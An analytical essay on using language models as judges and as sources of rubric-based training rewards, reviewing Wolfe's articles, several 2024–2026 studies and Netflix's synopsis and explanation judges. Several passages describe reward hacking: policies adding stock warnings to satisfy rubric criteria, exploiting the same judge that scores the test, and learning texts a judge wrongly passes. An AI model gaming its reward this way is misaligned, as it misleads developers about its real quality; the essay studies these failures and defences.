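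Wolfe was therefore right to warn about self-preference, but the raw figures available in 2024 made it look much larger than it was. A bias of several points matters mainly when the models' scores are close. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked five models in the same order when used as judges, and Claude placed GPT-4 Turbo above itself. But a bias of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni's team examined.

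### Does a panel of judges help?

Wolfe suggests countering self-preference by using several models as judges, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. Pat Verga and colleagues had proposed such panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which Awuni and colleagues cite as evidence that a diverse panel can outperform a single judge.

Averaging reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge in three favours a candidate by 6.7 points and the other two are neutral, the panel favours it by about 2.2 points. Wolfe's example panel would give this advantage to a Claude model competing with a Llama model, because none of the judges is a Llama model. Awuni's team found that when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each of the four families. Even that balanced panel isn't perfectly neutral, since the bias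 ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Judges can also make the same mistakes. Awuni's team cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli on correlated errors, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title suggests that nine judges can provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. Wolfe's advice works best if developers choose judges unrelated to any candidate, or include a judge related to each candidate, and don't treat each vote as independent evidence.

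### Checking a judge and training one

In *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, Wolfe explains how developers can test whether a judge works for their task. They collect examples like those it will evaluate in use, have people label them, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. He suggests 100 to 1,000 examples. If the judge agrees with 85% of the labels, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 100 examples and 2 with 1,000. He insists that people must first agree among themselves, because otherwise there is no reliable standard to compare the judge with.

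For yes-or-no verdicts, developers can count how often the judge is right, but a high rate can mislead. If the judge and the annotators each approve 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures Wolfe lists, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 85% then gives κ = 0.03/0.18 ≈ 0.17, which is poor. For scores on a scale, Wolfe recommends correlation. G-Eval, a 2023 method by Yang Liu and colleagues, reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on summarisation, a large advance at the time. But correlation misses constant errors, since a judge that scores every answer one point too high can still correlate perfectly with human ratings.

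Developers can also train their own judge. Wolfe gives several reasons to do so: a company can change a proprietary model without notice, each call costs money, and general-purpose models may be poor at applying specialised criteria. His main example is Prometheus, which Seungone Kim and colleagues built in 2023 from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. They began with 50 human-written scoring guides and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each guide and five responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 training examples. The five responses were similar in length so that the judge wouldn't learn to reward long ones.

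Wolfe reports that Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, about as high as GPT-4's, and that people preferred its feedback to GPT-4's in 58.67% of cases, finding it more critical and specific. But GPT-4 had written nearly all of the training data, so Prometheus could have learned any systematic errors in GPT-4's scoring, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal them. Wolfe notes that JudgeLM, another judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, was evaluated by its agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

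Trained judges also tend to generalise poorly. Wolfe cites a 2024 study by Hui Huang and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, which found that trained judges matched or beat GPT-4 on data like their training data but did worse on other tasks and were less fair. He doesn't find this surprising. Broader training data seems to help, since he also describes FLAMe, a family of judges that generalised well to new tasks after training on more than five million human judgements from over 100 tasks. Few developers could collect that much human data, and much of the appeal of using a judge was that it avoided the need for it.

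### Judges alongside people

Wolfe advises using judges "in tandem with human evaluation". Developers can use a judge to test ideas quickly, while people check its verdicts, interpret the results and watch for drift. He writes that nobody can ever be fully confident in a judge's evaluations, because of its biases.

Wang and colleagues tested dividing the work by having GPT-4 evaluate each pair six times, three in each order, and sending the 20% of pairs with the most scattered verdicts to people. Agreement with the majority of annotators rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the average for a single annotator, at a cost of about $23 instead of $30. This method finds only errors that make a judge's verdicts inconsistent. A judge that always picks the longer answer, or the one from its own model family, will give the same verdict six times, so people also need to check a random sample of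 the consistent verdicts.

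## The 2026 work: judge scores as training rewards, and a judge at Netflix

A judge's errors do more damage once developers train on its verdicts. A judge that overrates long answers distorts a ranking if it only evaluates finished models, but if its scores are the training reward, the policy learns to write longer answers. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe returns to training and looks at how developers might make a judge's scores reliable enough to use as rewards.

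### What a program can check

A verifiable reward is the 1 or 0 returned by a fixed check, such as a program that runs the policy's code against tests or compares its answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Such a check is harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers can train for longer. Wolfe notes that a long run against a reward model gives the policy more time to exploit a flaw in it.

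But no program can decide whether a short story is good or medical advice is complete, and Wolfe observes that models have improved less evenly on tasks like these. RLHF can train models on them, but a preference label merges every aspect of quality into one choice, so developers can't specify that accuracy should count for more than style. Labeling each aspect separately would solve this, but it would require more labels and a reward model for each aspect.

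Wolfe's middle way is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a judge uses to score a response. The criteria are often weighted and written for one prompt. He traces the idea to Constitutional AI, whose list of written principles he calls "basically a safety rubric". Developers can edit the principles when safety rules change, without collecting new labels.

The comparison is fair, but Anthropic used 16 general principles to train a reward model. With rubrics, each prompt usually has its own criteria, so someone has to write thousands of rubrics. The policy also trains directly on the judge's score as its reward. Wolfe warns that the constitutional approach works only where the judge is known to perform well.

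Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Rubrics as Rewards

The first experiment Wolfe covers is from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI. The researchers assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science ones. Both models were given the reference answers. Each rubric was supposed to have 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was about 7.5. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

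One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The criteria for a response include applying the dosing formula (essential), explaining why doctors give only part of the calculated amount at first (important), and mentioning what the patient's blood values indicate (optional).

The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In the first, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

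r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric contains only the three criteria above. A response that fails the second gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. A response that fails only the first, the dosing formula, still gets 0.5, so "essential" here means expensive to miss rather than compulsory.

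In the second way, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale. They don't have to set weights by hand, but they can't see how the judge weighs the criteria.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the others.

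Joint scoring did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, it produced a relative gain of up to 31% over training on plain 1-to-10 judge scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked poorly.

The advantage was much smaller when the plain judge could also see a reference answer. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

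| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain judge score | 23.9% |
| Judge score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the plain judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2, so about two-thirds of the total gain required no rubric.

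Wolfe reports these results accurately and stresses the need for "expert-curated references". Gunjal and colleagues describe the references more loosely, as written by experts or stronger models. Some contain very little. The reference for one chemistry question is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, yet the rubric has seven criteria, so o3-mini must have drawn most of them from the question or its own knowledge. One criterion requires the response to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers in the question, so a policy could lose reward for pointing out the mistake.

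The HealthBench gain also has a weakness that Wolfe doesn't mention. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would have earned higher rewards and a higher test score. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is safer evidence, because those questions have a correct option.

### Gaming the rubric

Rubrics don't rule out reward hacking. If many rubrics include a criterion about mentioning risks, the policy can satisfy it by adding a stock warning to every answer. Anthropic's policy similarly attached reassurances to its replies in 2022.

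Wolfe describes two defences. The first comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), in which Zenan Huang and colleagues trained a model in two phases, first on instruction-following and checkable tasks, then on creative ones. After the first phase they examined responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the exploits into types, and wrote a rubric that penalised them. According to Wolfe, this kept training from collapsing into reward hacking and let it run for many more steps. Huang's team also tried a veto, under which failing a critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others. A veto on the dosing formula would cut the 0.5 in the bicarbonate example to 0.

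The second defence is to change the rubric during training. Rulin Shao and colleagues did this in *DR Tulu* (2025), for a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. A language model with search tools writes the first criteria for each prompt, which stay in use throughout training. At every training step, a model reads the policy's latest responses and writes new criteria. Some reward useful things the rubric doesn't yet cover, and others penalise bad habits, including exploits.

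To keep the list short, the researchers retain the new criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation across responses. With pass-or-fail scores, a criterion that 8 of 16 responses pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that 15 pass has a standard deviation of 0.24. If all 16 pass, the standard deviation is 0 and the researchers drop the criterion, since it can't help the algorithm choose between the responses.

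The same rule would remove a criterion against an exploit if all 16 responses used the exploit, because they would all fail the criterion. The method therefore has to catch an exploit before every response uses it. Human inspection, as in Huang's project, can catch an exploit that has already spread, provided it produces suspicious scores and somebody recognises it.

### Does more detail make a judge more reliable?

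Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics make evaluation more reliable and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Gunjal and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size they tested and helped small ones most. Wolfe describes this accuracy as agreement with "preference annotations from human experts", but the researchers made the worse answer in each pair by editing a practitioner-approved one. The test therefore measured whether judges noticed planted flaws, which is probably easier than choosing between two independently written answers.

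Ten days before Wolfe's article appeared, a team at Meta published much less favourable results. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested two judges on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the judge picked the right response:

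| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined by Meta's method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered both judges' accuracy on both tests by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o fell below the 50% that guessing would give. Ties may be part of the reason, since two responses that meet the same criteria get the same score. Letting the model see eight sample responses before writing the rubric recovered most of the loss, but in three of the four cases the judge still did slightly better with no rubric.

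Meta's method starts from those rubrics. If more than two of the sample responses satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to separate them. It then removes duplicate criteria and any that favour a weak model's response over a strong one's. This last filter relies on the stronger model's response being better, which won't always be true. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

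The last step adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count twice. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict, which falls as this ratio rises:

(Σ w_k μ_k)² / (wᵀΣw).

μ_k measures how strongly criterion k favours the better response, and the Σ in the denominator is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. If m criteria are equally informative, equally noisy and equally weighted, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the ratio is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what a single criterion would give. Ten criteria with independent errors multiply the ratio by ten, but with a correlation of 0.5 they multiply it by only 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8, so lengthening a rubric may add little.

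Rubrics written without a reference raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to 32.0% for Gunjal's team, yet rubrics written from the prompt alone did great harm at Meta. The reason for the difference is less clear, though the tasks probably explain some of it. HealthBench scores responses by rubrics, so training on rubrics resembles the test, while many JudgeBench questions depend on a correct answer that a rubric writer may not have. Gunjal's team also left it to the judge to combine the criteria, whereas Meta added up separate verdicts.

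Later studies also suggest that the content of the criteria matters. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared hand-written and model-written checklists for judging reports. Judges passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist but at most 4.2% with the model-written one, mostly because its checks covered things outside the task, such as whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access. With no checklist, one judge passed every report that had missed a finding. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and that giving the judges more computation at run time didn't close the gap.

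Even a good criterion helps only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the conversations and responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. A judge that gives the same verdict when the criterion is reversed is scoring its general impression of the response, however detailed the rubric.

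Wolfe's general claim about detail is therefore too strong, but his article's conclusion is narrower and fits the evidence better. He writes there that rubric rewards are most reliable when the criteria are specific, based on references or retrieved information, and carefully curated, usually with human oversight. He also repeats his 2024 advice to check a judge against human labels, and says developers should calibrate it by tuning its prompt until it matches those labels well.

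### Judging synopses at Netflix

Wolfe helped build a system that follows this advice. In April 2026 he, Gabriela Alessio and Cameron Taylor described on Netflix's technology blog how the company judges its hundreds of thousands of show synopses, the short descriptions that help members choose what to watch. Its judges look for weak synopses weeks or months before a show's debut, so writers can fix them.

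According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, the team first had to get its own writers to agree. Three writers scored each of about 1,000 synopses from 1 to 4, and their scores often differed. The team switched to pass or fail, let writers consult past examples, and compiled a searchable list of common errors. After eight rounds of about 50 synopses each, agreement reached roughly 80%. For the final reference set of about 600 synopses, several writers scored each one, a language model combined their scores into a label, and writers reviewed cases where the scores differed substantially.

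A single prompt covering every criterion performed poorly, so each criterion, such as tone, clarity, precision or factuality, has its own judge. For subjective criteria like tone, the judge reasons with no length limit, then summarises its reasoning before giving a verdict, so that writers have something short to read. This raised accuracy on tone from 86.55% to 87.85%. If the team measured this on all 600 synopses, the difference is about eight of them, which could easily be chance.

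The team also samples some judges five times and rounds the average. If three of the five verdicts are passes, the average is 0.6 and the synopsis passes. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Five samples from one model share many errors, so the real gain is smaller. Sampling helped with tone and clarity but not with precision, where the judge wrote only short explanations and its verdicts hardly varied.

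Four judges check factuality, covering the plot, details such as genre and release date, the cast and crew, and awards. Each receives the information it needs, such as a plot summary or a list of awards. A synopsis fails if any judge fails it, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each judge wrongly failed 3% of accurate synopses, independently of the others, the four together would fail 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%. That rate is tolerable when a writer checks the result, but it would make a training reward noisy.

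The judges agree with the writers' consensus labels at least 85% of the time. The writers agree with each other 80% of the time, but this doesn't show that the judges are better than a writer, because the 80% doesn't measure agreement with the consensus. A language model also helped to produce the labels, and if it shares errors with the judges, the 85% is somewhat inflated. Self-preference could also affect the judges' scores, because Netflix drafts some synopses with language models, according to ZenML's *Automated Synopsis Generation Pipeline with Human-in-the-Loop Quality Control* (2025), and it hasn't named the model behind its judges.

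The team therefore also checked the scores against what members did. When synopses for the same show had different scores, the higher-scoring ones tended to attract more viewers, and fewer of those viewers stopped watching soon afterwards. The precision and clarity scores predicted this behavior best. Because the comparison was within shows, the result can't be explained by popular shows having better synopses. But Netflix didn't vary quality experimentally, so although the scores are useful predictors, the correlation doesn't show that raising a score will attract more viewers.

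### Monitoring a judge after launch

An agreement rate applies only to the examples tested and the time of the test. A second group at Netflix, which doesn't include Wolfe, has studied how to keep checking a judge after that. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe judges for the short texts that explain why Netflix recommends a title. If a text fails, the model that generates the texts receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. The system drops any text that still fails.

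Every week, at least three people rate each text in a sample of about 300, weighted toward new titles. Their majority verdict is the standard. The researchers score the judge and each person against it, and they raise an alert if

judge's score < mean of the people's scores − 2 × their standard deviation.

Suppose the three people correctly reject 84%, 87% and 90% of the bad texts. The mean is 87, the standard deviation is 3, and the judge must reach 81%. If they reject 75%, 85% and 95%, the mean is 85, the standard deviation is 10, and the judge needs only 65%. This rule avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard, but a real decline can go unnoticed in a week when the raters happen to disagree.

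An alert triggers an automatic revision of the rubric, which a person must approve before it goes live. No alert occurred during the five-week trial, so this part has been tested only offline. In the weekly reviews, people still noticed problems that the agreement scores didn't reflect. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When problems recurred, the experts revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judges use.

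In the trial, which covered tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and browsing sessions that ended in a successful play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so these figures measure the effect of showing explanations and don't isolate the judge's contribution.

Kong and colleagues suggest using the judge's scores as a reward to train the model that writes the explanations. They would treat the compulsory criteria as constraints and optimise only the softer ones, so that better style couldn't make up for a misleading claim. The writing model could then learn to produce the confusing texts that the judge passes, and Netflix would depend even more on people to find them.
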